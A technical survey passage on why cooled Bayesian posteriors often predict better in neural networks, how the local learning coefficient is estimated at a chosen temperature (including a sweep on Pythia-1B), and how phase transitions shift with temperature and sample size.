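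Bachmann and colleagues tested that last case with networks whose layers are built to treat an image the same when it is flipped or given a quarter turn. Adding quarter turns to the augmentation considerably lowered the best temperature of an ordinary ResNet-20, but hardly changed it for the network built to ignore them. They also trained a nearly invariant network using only flips and quarter turns, with B = 150. Its predictions at T = 150, which is equivalent to counting each original once, were almost as good as at the best temperature. Adding random 10° rotations, which do affect this network, moved the optimum away from 150. The theory predicted all of these shifts. However, a temperature matches a count exactly only in the simplified cases, so a single temperature is an approximation for a real network.

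### Shrinking the dataset

Changing the dataset size n should help distinguish curation from a bad prior as the reason cooling helps. If every label represents S votes, a random subset of the data has the same S, so the best temperature should not change. In the log posterior, the prior is a single term, while the likelihood is a sum over n examples. A prior that favors bad functions therefore does the most harm when n is small, and cooling should help more there.

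Noci and colleagues used this difference to test the two explanations. Their main dataset was SVHN, which has about 73,000 training photographs of house numbers. They drew random subsets of between 4,096 and 32,768 images and sampled the weights of a ResNet-20, with a standard Gaussian prior on each weight. For each subset they ran a separate chain at each of six temperatures between 0.001 and 1, and repeated the runs with three random seeds. They used no data augmentation, and gave smaller subsets more epochs so that every run had the same number of gradient updates. They measured the cold posterior effect as the test loss at the best temperature divided by the test loss at T = 1. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a lower ratio means a stronger one.

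| Data | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, all images | ResNet-20 | T = 1 close to optimal |
| SVHN subsets | ResNet-20 | effect appears and strengthens as n shrinks |
| MNIST subsets | three hidden layers of 20 units | clear effect at small n |
| IMDB subsets | CNN-LSTM | clear effect at small n |
| CIFAR-10 subsets | ResNet-20 | almost no effect at any size |
| Two Gaussian clusters in the plane | one hidden layer of 20 units | effect strengthens as n shrinks |

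Noci and colleagues report the ratios only in graphs. Letting the number of gradient updates shrink with the dataset gave nearly identical results on SVHN. The IMDB result agrees with Wenzel and colleagues' earlier finding that the T = 1 ensemble deteriorated quickly as the number of reviews fell. In the two-cluster task, the best boundary is a straight line, which the network can represent. With 32 training points, the posterior gave a simpler boundary at T = 0.01 than at T = 1, which suggests that the Gaussian prior puts too much weight on complicated functions.

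The pattern on SVHN, MNIST and IMDB favors the bad-prior explanation, but less decisively than it first appears, because the ratio measures how much cooling helps, not which temperature is best. In regular models, temperature has less influence on predictions as n grows, so the ratio could approach 1 even if the best β never changed. Better evidence against the curation explanation is that the complete SVHN and CIFAR-10 datasets, both curated, showed no cold posterior effect without augmentation.

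The experiment also leaves open whether cooling replaces the missing examples. If it did, the best effective sample size nβ would stay constant, so the best β would rise eightfold when the dataset shrank from 32,768 images to 4,096. That shift would be hard to detect with six temperatures spread over a factor of a thousand. Noci and colleagues also used full tempering, which narrows the prior as the temperature falls, so some of the improvement may come from the narrower prior.

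Two further results show how hard it is to isolate the prior's effect. Aitchison found a strong cold effect even when optimizing rather than sampling the weights of a ResNet-18 without batch normalization. Optimization has no posterior width to reduce, so the effect must have come from the balance between data and prior. Aitchison takes this as support for curation, but a prior that is too strong would also produce it. Nabarro and colleagues report Fortuin and colleagues' finding that a prior with spatially correlated filters improved a ResNet on CIFAR-10 but made the cold posterior effect larger.

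### Label noise that the model overestimates

A cold posterior can also predict best when every example is counted correctly. Noci and colleagues report that Adlam, Snoek and Smith showed this for Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula. If the model assumes more label noise than there is, cooling improves its predictions. The best β then reflects the ratio of assumed to actual noise, as it seemed to in the concrete and energy data of Ng and colleagues.

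A classifier has no noise variance to set, so the mistake is harder to see. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) explains it with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Suppose every set of 100 class probabilities is equally plausible before we see an image's label. This is like having seen one imaginary label from each class. After one real label, the expected probability of the correct class is 2/101, or about 2%. Such a model is very unsure even of its own training labels, although the labels in these datasets are almost always right.

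Two methods can raise the expected probability of the correct class when there is one real label and 100 imaginary ones, one for each class. Tempering counts the real label β times, which makes the probability (1 + β)/(100 + β), or 50.5% when β = 100. The "noisy Dirichlet" model instead gives the imaginary labels less weight. If each has a weight of 0.01 and the real label counts once, the probability is also 50.5%. Because the second method gives the same result without repeating any data, the success of β = 100 would not be evidence that each label is worth a hundred.

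Aitchison found that adding random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels weakened the cold posterior effect and eventually reversed it. Both accounts predict this, because curation is one reason labels contain less noise than a model assumes.

### The same posterior with a different likelihood and prior

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Yijie Zhang's thesis, generalizes this point. Any tempered likelihood can be split into two factors:

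$$p(y\mid x,w)^\beta=\frac{p(y\mid x,w)^\beta}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x,w)^\beta}\;\times\;\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x,w)^\beta.$$

The first factor is a proper likelihood, sharper than the original when β is above 1. The second doesn't depend on the observed label, so we can move it into the prior. If a network gives an image's two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, then at β = 2 the new likelihood gives them 0.84 and 0.16, and the prior factor is 0.58. The factor is 0.5 for a network that gives each class a probability of 0.5, and 0.98 for one that gives either class a probability of 0.99. The new prior therefore favors networks that make confident predictions on the training inputs, whether or not those predictions are correct.

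Aitchison's curation model uses the same split. With β = S, the first factor is the probability of the label given that the labelers agreed, and the second is the probability that they agreed. The algebra doesn't determine whether β is a count. If S people actually voted, their agreement is an observation, and the second factor belongs with the data. Otherwise, the second factor is an assumption about the network's confidence.

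The equivalence holds for the posterior but not for the usual way of predicting from it. Someone who believed the sharper likelihood would also use it to predict new examples, but most cold posterior experiments predict with the original likelihood.

### Underfitting, and what one new example would do

Zhang's thesis defines a cold posterior effect as a test loss that falls as β rises slightly above 1, with only the likelihood tempered. It defines underfitting as the existence of some other distribution with both a lower training loss and a lower test loss than the posterior. Cooling always lowers the average training loss (unless all the parameters fit equally well), so whenever the effect is present, a slightly cooled posterior is such a distribution. The thesis concludes that there is no cold posterior effect without underfitting. Defined this way, underfitting is closer to a restatement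 of the effect than to a cause, and label noise, a bad prior or augmentation could each be responsible.

A second theorem is more informative, because it connects temperature to a real new example. Temperature has no first-order effect on the predictive loss at β = 1 exactly when updating the posterior on one new example would, on average, leave its fit to the old examples unchanged. The same algebra gives the rate of change at any temperature:

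$$\frac{d}{d\beta}(\text{predictive loss})=n\big(\langle L_n\rangle_{\text{after}}-\langle L_n\rangle_{\text{before}}\big).$$

The right side compares the average training loss on the original n examples before and after the update, averaged over possible new examples. Cooling improves predictions when new data would improve the posterior's fit to the old data, and harms them when new data would worsen it. For the mean of a Gaussian at β = 1, a new example narrows the posterior, which improves the old fit, and shifts its center, which worsens it. These two effects cancel exactly when averaged over datasets. The identity also holds for neural networks, but it gives only the direction in which to change β and doesn't show that any β would reproduce the posterior from a larger dataset.

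In the thesis's experiments, a small convolutional network on MNIST showed a strong cold posterior effect under a very narrow prior (standard deviation 0.0005) and a much weaker one under a standard prior. A sharper softmax and a larger network each weakened the effect too. In linear regression with exact inference, the effect was much weaker with 50 data points than with 5, which agrees with the subsampling results of Noci and colleagues. When the model assumed too little noise, warming the posterior helped instead of cooling it.

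The thesis explains the effect of augmentation without correcting the data count. For single draws from the posterior, the benefit of slight cooling equals the covariance, across the posterior, between the total training loss and the population loss. Realistic augmentation makes the training loss a better guide to the population loss, so this covariance rises. Augmentation also removes some of the sampling noise from the posterior's exponent, so cooling amplifies less of it. In an experiment from the thesis with an unrealistic augmentation that scrambled the pixels of the training images, slight cooling made single draws worse.

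### Bounds and approximations

Pitas and Arbel question the assumption that β = 1 should be best once the likelihood and prior are right. Bayes' theorem describes beliefs about parameters, and doesn't guarantee a low error on new examples from a finite sample. PAC-Bayesian bounds do give such a guarantee, with high probability, and the tightest ones contain a temperature of their own. For a classifier whose average training error is r, one bound due to Catoni is

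$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\frac{1-e^{-\beta r-K}}{1-e^{-\beta}},\qquad K=\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where KL is the posterior's divergence from the prior and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Nothing in it singles out β = 1. With no training errors and K = 0.05, the bound is 0.077 at β = 1 and falls toward 0.049 as β grows. With 30% training errors and K = 0.01, it is 0.42 at β = 1 and 0.37 at β = 0.3. (These figures keep the posterior fixed, whereas in practice it changes with β.)

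Pitas and Arbel then derive a bound for a linearized network and find that β interacts with the curvature of the loss and with the solution that training reached. They conclude that temperature can't simply correct for a misspecified prior or likelihood. To check this, they trained ten networks with similar training and test errors on each of four image datasets, and fitted a Gaussian approximation to the posterior around each solution. At some fixed temperatures, the test error of these approximate posteriors varied widely among the ten, although the data, likelihood and prior were the same.

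This is good evidence about local approximations, but weaker evidence about exact posteriors, which don't depend on where training ended. A related experiment with a more detailed Gaussian approximation gives more direct evidence against a single correct data count. The coldest posterior almost always had the best accuracy, but the posterior with the best log-probability on the same test images was cold, warm or ordinary depending on the dataset.

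Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared the influence of the prior with that of the approximation. They used Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, which differ greatly in how much probability they give to large weights. They combined these with seven approximate methods on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ and without augmentation. (The Laplace approximation could be used with only some of the priors.)

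Changing the method affected the results much more than changing the prior, which left the accuracy curves for a given method nearly overlapping. The two mean-field variational methods needed strong cooling, while the Laplace approximation gave mixed results. Methods that train a group of networks and push them apart were much less sensitive to temperature, particularly when they pushed apart the weights instead of the predictions. The amount of cooling therefore can't be a count of evidence, because it differed between methods that used the same data, likelihood and prior. For the variational methods, Cheng and colleagues cite Odgers and others, who showed that the approximation can overestimate the variance of predictions and that cooling partly compensates.

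Cheng and colleagues caution that this doesn't make priors unimportant. They kept each prior's settings fixed and tried only simple families, so the study gives little evidence about the effect of a prior's scale, which was large in Zhang's thesis. They also chose learning rates and batch sizes by accuracy, separately at each temperature, which may have hidden some differences in the other scores.

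### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations can be true together, since they concern different parts of the calculation:

| Explanation | What β adjusts | Is β a count? | Expected best β as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curation | votes per label | yes, if the discarded images are included | unchanged |
| Correlated augmentation | weight of altered copies | yes, in altered examples | unchanged |
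| Overestimated label noise | sharpness of the likelihood | no | unchanged |
| Bad prior | influence of the prior | no | moves toward 1 |
| Poor approximation | width of the approximate posterior | no | depends on the method |

Curation is a special case of overestimated label noise in which β can also be read as a number of votes. The underfitting theorem is compatible with every row of the table because it describes when cooling helps but doesn't explain why. Noci and colleagues produced a cold posterior effect separately with synthetic curation, augmentation and small samples, and they don't expect there to be a single fix.

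The evidence rules out any of these as the only cause. Curation alone can't explain why T = 1 works well on the complete SVHN and CIFAR-10 datasets. Augmentation can't explain an effect on unaugmented subsets, and a poor approximation can't explain an effect in linear regression with an exact posterior.

Even where β is a real count, it doesn't count new examples. If ten people label the same 1,000 photographs and agree on every one, the dataset has 10,000 votes on 1,000 distinct examples.

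## Measuring a trained network's complexity at a chosen temperature

Researchers who study cold posteriors judge a temperature by the predictions it gives, but those who apply singular learning theory mostly use temperature to measure the complexity of one trained network. They sample weights near the trained ones to estimate the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), which is the learning coefficient λ of that neighborhood. To do this they must choose a value of nβ, which is often far below the number of training examples.

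### From trained weights to an estimate

The usual estimator comes from Lau and colleagues, and Hoogland and colleagues explain how they applied it to small transformers. It starts at the trained weights w* and adds a restoring force to the tempered posterior, so that samples stay nearby:

$$p(w)\propto\exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big).$$

The constant γ sets the strength of the pull toward w*. Langevin sampling then repeats the update

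$$w\leftarrow w-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_b(w)+\gamma\,(w-w^*)\Big)+\text{Gaussian noise of variance }\epsilon,$$

where L_b is the average loss on a random batch of b examples. The last step is to average the loss over the run, written ⟨L_n⟩, and compute

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\langle L_n\rangle-L_n(w^*)\big).$$

Noise raises the average loss more when the loss rises steeply in every direction than when many directions are flat, because the weights can move along flat directions without raising the loss. The excess loss is about λ/(nβ), by the same expansion that WBIC relies on, so multiplying it by nβ gives approximately λ. In a quadratic valley, each direction contributes one half to λ.

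For a language model with about three million weights, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 independent chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). This took about 200 GPU hours. To save computation, they averaged the batch losses the sampler had already calculated instead of evaluating L_n on the full dataset.

As in the ordinary Langevin update, n and β appear only as the product nβ, which is why Hoogland and colleagues call β "a multiplier" on dataset size. The number of examples could also affect the estimates through L_n, but they found that once the pool from which they drew batches was large enough, enlarging it further left the estimates almost unchanged. With a pool that large and nβ fixed, the estimate is a property of the population loss around w* and does not depend on the actual n.

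### Choosing nβ in practice

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, as in WBIC, but Hoogland and colleagues found this impractical. The update is stable only if the step size ε shrinks in proportion to 1/(nβ). In flat directions the weights drift about √ε per step, so travelling a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to nβ. Choosing batches at random also adds noise, whose variance relative to that of the intended noise grows like nβ/b, where b is the batch size. A large nβ therefore requires both long chains and large batches.

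They replaced n/log n with b/log b, where b is the batch size. The language model's batch size was 100, the most that fit in memory, so nβ was 21.7. For a second set of transformers, trained on regression problems, they sampled from about a million examples. The settings they list for these give an nβ of about 67, while the original rule would give about 76,000.

Other researchers treat nβ as a setting to tune. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger nβ keeps the samples closer to w* and reduces the bias, which falls like 1/log(nβ), but the chain moves less and the estimate gets noisier. If nβ is too small, the chain may cross into another valley, and the estimate is then no longer local. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used an nβ of 300 and a γ of 50,000 to sample around a model with nine billion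 parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) lists n, β and γ as hyperparameters.

The usual criterion for choosing nβ is whether the sampler behaves well. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejects settings if the loss has large spikes, fails to level off, stays correlated for too long, or levels off at different values in different chains. It looks for settings that work at every checkpoint of a model, and leaves the procedure's robustness to future work. A stable chain shows that the sampler can handle a given nβ, but not that this nβ corresponds to any particular amount of data.

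An estimate at nβ = 21.7 describes the network at a coarse scale. Hoogland and colleagues average the language model's loss over token positions, so the data have the weight of only about 22 predicted tokens. An estimate of 50 would mean that the sampled networks were on average 2.3 nats per token worse than the trained one (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). At this scale, the estimate cannot detect structures whose removal would change the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat.

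The estimate also does not describe a network trained on nβ examples, because the center w* comes from training on the whole dataset and the restoring force keeps the samples near it. A network trained on only nβ examples would usually have ended up with different weights.

### The estimate depends on the scale of the loss

Changing β is equivalent to multiplying the loss by a constant, which doesn't affect λ because λ is an exponent. Sweeping the temperature therefore can't reveal anything about λ in the limit of infinite nβ, but at finite nβ the estimate of λ changes with β.

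Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the exact result for a quadratic loss. If μ_i is the curvature in direction i, then

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{n\beta\,\mu_i}{n\beta\,\mu_i+\gamma}.$$

A direction counts for nearly one half if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ), and for almost nothing if it is well below. For the nine-billion-parameter model, γ/(nβ) is about 170. As an example of the effect, suppose γ = 1 and a valley has 11,100 directions with three different curvatures:

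| nβ | 100 directions, curvature 1 | 1,000 directions, curvature 0.001 | 10,000 directions, curvature 0.000001 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 49.5 | 45.5 | 0.5 | 95 |
| 10⁴ | 50 | 455 | 50 | 554 |
| 10⁶ | 50 | 500 | 2,500 | 3,050 |
| → ∞ | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 5,550 |

Multiplying the loss by 100 moves each row of the table to the next one down and leaves the last row unchanged. The model in this example is regular, so the estimate can depend on temperature even when a model isn't singular.

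Singular models also approach their limit slowly because their estimates have errors of order 1/log(nβ), which practitioners expect. The earlier network y = abx has λ = 1/2, but even without a restoring force, its estimate on the population loss is only 0.33 at nβ = 100, 0.40 at 10⁴ and 0.43 at 10⁶. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) tests estimators on a similar toy loss, u²v², and allows for a target somewhat below 1/2 at an inverse temperature of 10⁴. Such errors are tolerable if the estimate is already close to λ, but for a large network the estimate may still be rising at every usable nβ.

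### A network that learns to output zero

Vaintrob, in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, looks for the simplest case in which this happens. ("SLT" is singular learning theory.) The network has one input, one output and 128 hidden units:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{128}u_i\tanh(v_i x).$$

The network has 256 parameters, its inputs are standard Gaussian, and the correct output is always zero. Vaintrob computes the population loss almost exactly by numerical integration, without a dataset, and samples from the tempered posterior defined by that loss. The quantity called n is therefore an inverse temperature rather than a dataset size.

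To see what the sampler can detect, one can write f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family of increasingly wiggly functions suited to Gaussian inputs. The loss is then the sum of the squared coefficients. Because tanh is odd, only the odd-numbered polynomials appear, and their contributions shrink very fast. If the inner weights v_i are at most 1, the squared coefficient of the kth polynomial falls roughly like e^{−π√k}. It affects the posterior only if n times this number is at least about one. Each polynomial that matters can add at most one half to the estimate:

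| n (inverse temperature) | Polynomials that matter | Most they can add to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 2 | 1 |
| 10⁶ | 10 | 5 |
| 10⁹ | 22 | 11 |
| 10¹² | 39 | 19.5 |

*A rough count that ignores constant factors.*

The number of relevant polynomials grows as the square of log n. Vaintrob conjectured that the estimate does too, and the results of a sampling experiment were consistent with this, though sampling at low temperature is hard to get right. If so, the free energy would grow as the cube of log n, rather than in proportion to log n as in Watanabe's expansion.

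Vaintrob originally gave the theoretical value of λ as 64. If all 128 output weights u_i are zero, the output is zero whatever the inner weights are, and each of these 128 constraints contributes one half to λ. By the count above, the estimate could not reach 64 until n was around 10²⁰ or more. Vaintrob describes the data needed as larger than the visible universe.

But 64 is wrong. A reader pointed this out in the comments on *Learning zero*, and Watanabe did so by email. The true value is much lower, because the network can also come close to zero by making its inner weights small. Suppose that all h of them have size n^{−s}. The prior probability of this is about n^{−sh}, which adds sh to λ. In return, the kth term of the network's Taylor series shrinks by a factor of n^{−sk}. Constraining its coefficient then costs only 1/2 − sk, and terms beyond k = 1/(2s) cost nothing. The total is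 about

$$sh+\frac{1}{8s},$$

which is smallest at s = 1/√(8h), where it equals √(h/2). For 128 hidden units that is 8. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning in Wide Neural Networks* (2026) proves an upper bound for wide networks that has this value for one input and one output. Since tanh has only odd terms, the same reasoning gives an even lower figure here, about 5.7.

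Vaintrob accepted the correction but maintained that it didn't affect the main issue. For this network, the correction matters a lot. If every relevant polynomial adds its full half, the estimate reaches 8 when n is about 5 × 10⁷, which is a lot of data for learning zero but not an astronomical amount. The argument is stronger for wider networks. With 10,000 hidden units, the bound is 71, and the same curve doesn't reach that until n is about 10²³.

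One commenter also noted that the argument needs λ to grow with the width, which it doesn't in a two-layer linear network. With one input and one output, such a network has λ = 1/2 at any width. Vaintrob agreed, and added that activation functions with few terms in their Taylor series would behave similarly. This weakens the post's claim that the choice of analytic activation function doesn't matter.

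Another commenter distinguished two idealizations that the post tends to conflate: replacing the training loss with the population loss, and taking n to infinity. Vaintrob's experiment makes only the first, so it leaves out the sampling noise of a real dataset. This is acceptable for the leading behavior of the free energy but would not be for prediction error. The same commenter suggested that a paper by Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet already deals with how the estimate depends on such modes. Vaintrob replied that the paper takes a different approach, simplifying the training signal but still analyzing the geometry of the resulting loss.

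### Losses that are only nearly singular

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob argues more broadly that almost any small imperfection in the architecture or the data destroys the exact singularity that Watanabe's theorem requires of the population loss. For example, the loss (ab)² has λ = 1/2. Adding 10⁻⁸(a² + b²) makes the minimum unique and quadratic, so λ becomes 1. But when nβ is well below 10⁸, the posterior behaves as if the loss were still (ab)².

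This example shows why the estimate should not be equated with the limiting λ, and also why it is useful. The limit depends on a detail that no realistic dataset could reveal, while a measurement at nβ = 10⁴ detects the near-singularity that governs learning at that scale. Vaintrob thinks singularities probably do matter in real networks, at fairly coarse scales and in small parts of the model.

Two further arguments concern cases where no nearby singular model seems to help. The first case is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, a common test of how networks come to generalize. Vaintrob cites a calculation for networks trained with squared error that predicts the posterior accurately and agrees with experiments. To leading order, each hidden unit's weights are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so each unit adds a fixed amount to the free energy, given by an integral over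 that distribution. Singular learning theory would instead predict a rational coefficient determined by the geometry around a single solution. According to Vaintrob, the calculation holds until n is exponential in the number of hidden units.

The second argument concerns approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones, as in LoRA, a method for fine-tuning large models with few parameters. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts in different directions. If some are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger, the theory gives the right free energy once n is large enough. In trained networks, however, the bulk of the singular values falls off smoothly, roughly like i^{−α} with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.5 the ith squared singular value is 1/i, so detecting it takes a number of examples proportional to i. Ten times as much data therefore reveals about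 ten times as many directions, and there is never a gap below which the remaining values can be treated as zero. Vaintrob reports that in this case the theory predicts even the growth rate of the free energy incorrectly.

Vaintrob calls this second failure "particularly damning", but the post omits most of the mathematics. Vaintrob also concedes that factoring one frozen matrix may be a poor model of Bayesian learning in general. Both arguments are against using singularities to explain the estimate. Vaintrob still considers the estimate itself well founded and compares it to a heat capacity.

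Vaintrob makes an exception for linear networks, at least on highly symmetric tasks. Researchers can also check the estimator against known answers on these networks. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Samplers that adapt the step size for each parameter, such as SGLD variants based on RMSProp and Adam, estimated the LLC best. These tests show that the sampling can work on large networks, but they can't show whether a nonlinear network has a limiting value that can be reached in practice.

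### A temperature sweep in a billion-parameter model

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues measured how the estimate varies with temperature in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters and 154 public checkpoints. They made a separate estimate for each of its 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs (the feedforward blocks between attention layers), varying that component's weights while holding the others fixed. The model's task was to predict the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets.

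They changed the standard method in two ways. First, their loss is the divergence between the altered network's predictions and the original's, so the trained weights are exactly at its minimum. Second, they defined a region in which predictions are preserved. Its conditions include a divergence of at most 0.02 nats and a change in accuracy of at most two percentage points. Distances are relative to the typical size of the weights, and the radius r is the standard deviation of the Gaussian that keeps samples near the center, so γ = 1/r².

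The sweep covered seven components, six checkpoints, three radii (0.05, 0.15 and 0.4) and five values of nβ from 10² to 10⁶. Since n was about 5,500 scored positions, β ranged from about 0.02 to 180. For each of the 630 combinations, four chains used the actual loss and four used its quadratic approximation. All chains used a Langevin sampler with full-dataset gradients and a correction step that rejects some moves.

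Only 405 of the 630 pairs passed their test that the four chains agreed and contained enough independent draws. Most failures were in two places:

- At nβ of 10⁵ and above, the steepest directions forced the sampler to take tiny steps, so it explored the other directions too slowly.
- At the largest radius, the MLP samples left the region where predictions are preserved.

At nβ up to 10⁴ and the two smaller radii, where the chains did pass, the estimate was proportional to nβ. The data were too weak to narrow the posterior noticeably, so the sampler drew from the Gaussian around w* and measured the average loss there. In a separate comparison at nβ = 1,000 and r = 0.1, the estimate ranked all 144 components almost exactly as the sum of their curvatures did, with a rank correlation of 0.997. An estimate at such a setting therefore measures average curvature and can't yet be read as a count.

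To reach colder temperatures without sampling, Ji and colleagues computed the distribution of curvatures in every component and applied the quadratic formula. The result depends on nβ and γ only through the ratio nβ/γ. The table applies their median ratios at the final checkpoint to an attention head of typical steepness, so its figures are approximate:

| nβ/γ | Estimate for a typical attention head |
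|---|---|
| 10² | 4 |
| 10³ | 29 |
| 10⁴ | 140 |
| 10⁵ | 540 |
| 10⁶ | 2,150 |

A head has about 2.1 million parameters, so a regular model of that size would have a limit of about a million. The estimate is far below that and still roughly quadruples with each tenfold increase in nβ. Ji and colleagues found no plateau up to nβ = 10⁸, where the growth was even faster, because the curvatures form a continuous range. An error that shrinks like 1/log(nβ) cannot account for growth this fast.

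This supports Vaintrob's view that the estimate should always be reported with its scale. This evidence is weaker on singularities, because the figures come from a quadratic approximation. Ji and colleagues checked the next correction directly for nβ/γ up to 10⁴ and found it was well under 1% of the estimate in most cases, but only at small radii, where a smooth loss is bound to look quadratic.

### When the sampler leaves the neighborhood

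Hoogland and colleagues list three ways SGLD goes wrong. If the gradient term is too large, the estimates explode. If the step size is too small, the chain doesn't converge. If the restoring force is too weak, the chain escapes to a better solution, and the estimate can turn negative.

The third failure can occur even when the loss at the center is only slightly above its minimum. Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvature 1 in a single direction, and nβ = 636 and γ = 100. The estimate is 0.43 when centered at the minimum. If the center is 0.1 away, the loss could fall by only 0.005, but the estimate is −2.7. Large models are rarely at an exact minimum of the loss on the task a researcher uses to probe them.

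Ji and colleagues ran ordinary SGLD on Pythia-1B with the same values of nβ and γ. Here nβ was 636, which is n/log n for their 5,475 scored positions. They tested five components and the full model at four checkpoints, with two chains each, and also tried nβ = 1,700 and two step sizes. Every chain ended outside the region where predictions are preserved. After 160 steps, the weights had typically moved by three to seven times their own size. At the smaller step size, the median estimate was −172 at nβ = 636 and −544 at nβ = 1,700, because the gradient had in effect fine-tuned the model on the bracket task. At the larger step size, the full model and the MLPs diverged.

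A very low nβ caused a different problem by letting the sampler move too far from the trained model to measure its neighborhood. In a sweep over every component and checkpoint, Ji and colleagues had used nβ = 1.77 and almost no restoring force. The sampled versions of the final full model had an average loss of 10.6 nats on the closing brackets, compared with 1.4 for the trained model and 10.8 for guessing uniformly among all tokens.

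Strengthening the restoring force doesn't solve this. Keeping the weights within about 5% of their typical size requires a γ of about 700,000, at which the data have almost no influence and the chain samples only the Gaussian around w*. Ji and colleagues conclude that one has to enforce the region directly, by excluding samples that fall outside it.

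## Phase changes as temperature or sample size varies

An estimate of λ around one set of trained weights describes a single neighborhood. The full posterior covers many neighborhoods, and as the effective sample size nβ grows, its mass can move between regions, called *phases*, whose solutions differ in structure. The free energies of these phases depend mainly on nβ, so cooling and adding data should cause similar phase changes. This holds for some structures but not for others, such as memorized examples.

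### When one phase overtakes another

Suppose a simple phase ignores some pattern in the data, while a complex phase captures it by fixing several more weights. Let ΔL be the drop in population loss from the simple phase to the complex one, and Δλ the rise in the learning coefficient. Up to bounded terms, the free energy of a phase is nβL + λ log(nβ), so the two phases exchange dominance when

$$n\beta\,\Delta L=\Delta\lambda\,\log(n\beta).$$

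With ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 2, this happens near nβ = 1,460, where both sides equal 14.6. The complex phase's share of the posterior mass rises gradually, from 5% at nβ = 1,110 to 95% at nβ = 1,790.

These figures assume perfectly representative data. If the difference in log-likelihood on a single example has a standard deviation of 0.14, sampling noise scatters the complex phase's advantage in fit at the threshold as follows:

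| Data | Mean advantage | Standard deviation across datasets | nβ at which the complex phase leads in 5% and in 95% of datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 examples, β = 1 | 14.6 | 5.3 | 700 and 2,800 |
| 1,000,000 examples, β = 0.00146 | 14.6 | 0.2 | 1,420 and 1,500 |

Tempering the posterior on the large dataset therefore gives the typical threshold but not how much it varies between datasets. At the threshold, the tempered posterior always splits about evenly between the phases, whereas with 1,460 real examples, one phase or the other has more than 95% of the posterior mass in over half of datasets.

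The typical threshold also shifts somewhat, because a very warm posterior gains almost nothing from fitting noise, and that gain is normally larger for the complex phase. If both phases are regular, the threshold for a very warm posterior is about 1,690 instead of 1,460.

Cooling the posterior on a small dataset causes a larger error in the other direction. With 100 examples, the complex phase starts to dominate on average at β ≈ 4.8, an effective sample size of only 480. At that point, two thirds of the complex phase's advantage in fit comes from noise.

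### Ties that chance decides

Two phases can also have the same population loss but make different predictions. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, give an example in which the true curve rises, stays flat and then falls, and the model is a single S-shaped curve. The model can follow the rise or the fall but not both, and its two best fits are mirror images of each other.

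Chance differences of order √n in the total training loss then determine which fit receives the most posterior weight. They lower the average free energy by a term proportional to √n, which grows faster than λ log n. Nagayasu and Watanabe keep β in their derivation, and with free energy defined as it is here, the term is proportional to β√n. This is √β times the term for nβ real examples, as expected from the general rule for sampling noise.

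Varying the temperature on one dataset never changes which of two fits is favored, because the inverse temperature β multiplies the difference in their training losses without changing its sign. With fresh datasets of increasing size, the favored fit would vary at random.

### Polygons in a toy network

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied phases in a network small enough to sample thoroughly. (Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions.) The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs them:

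$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

Each input has an arrow in the plane, given by a column of W, and a bias. The phases correspond to regular polygons. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In the 6-gon, all six arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon. The 5⁺-gon is a 5-gon in which the network always outputs a small constant for the ignored input.

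| Phase | λ | Loss | Cost under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.0687 | 3.62 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.0618 | 3.63 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.0482 | 6.38 |

Going from the 5-gon to the 6-gon fixes two weights and a bias that were free before, which adds 3/2 to λ. Using the leading terms alone, the predicted transition is at n = 445. The 6-gon also has longer arrows, which are less likely under the standard Gaussian prior. Chen and colleagues include this effect as a constant term, which raises the prediction by 35%, to 601. For an earlier transition, from a variant of the 4-gon to the 5-gon, the constant term raises the prediction by 16%, from 327 to 380.

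To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at β = 1, with ten datasets at each sample size, and classified the samples by their number of corners. The 6-gon replaced the 5-gon between n = 600 and n = 700, as predicted. The classification became unreliable below about 400 examples.

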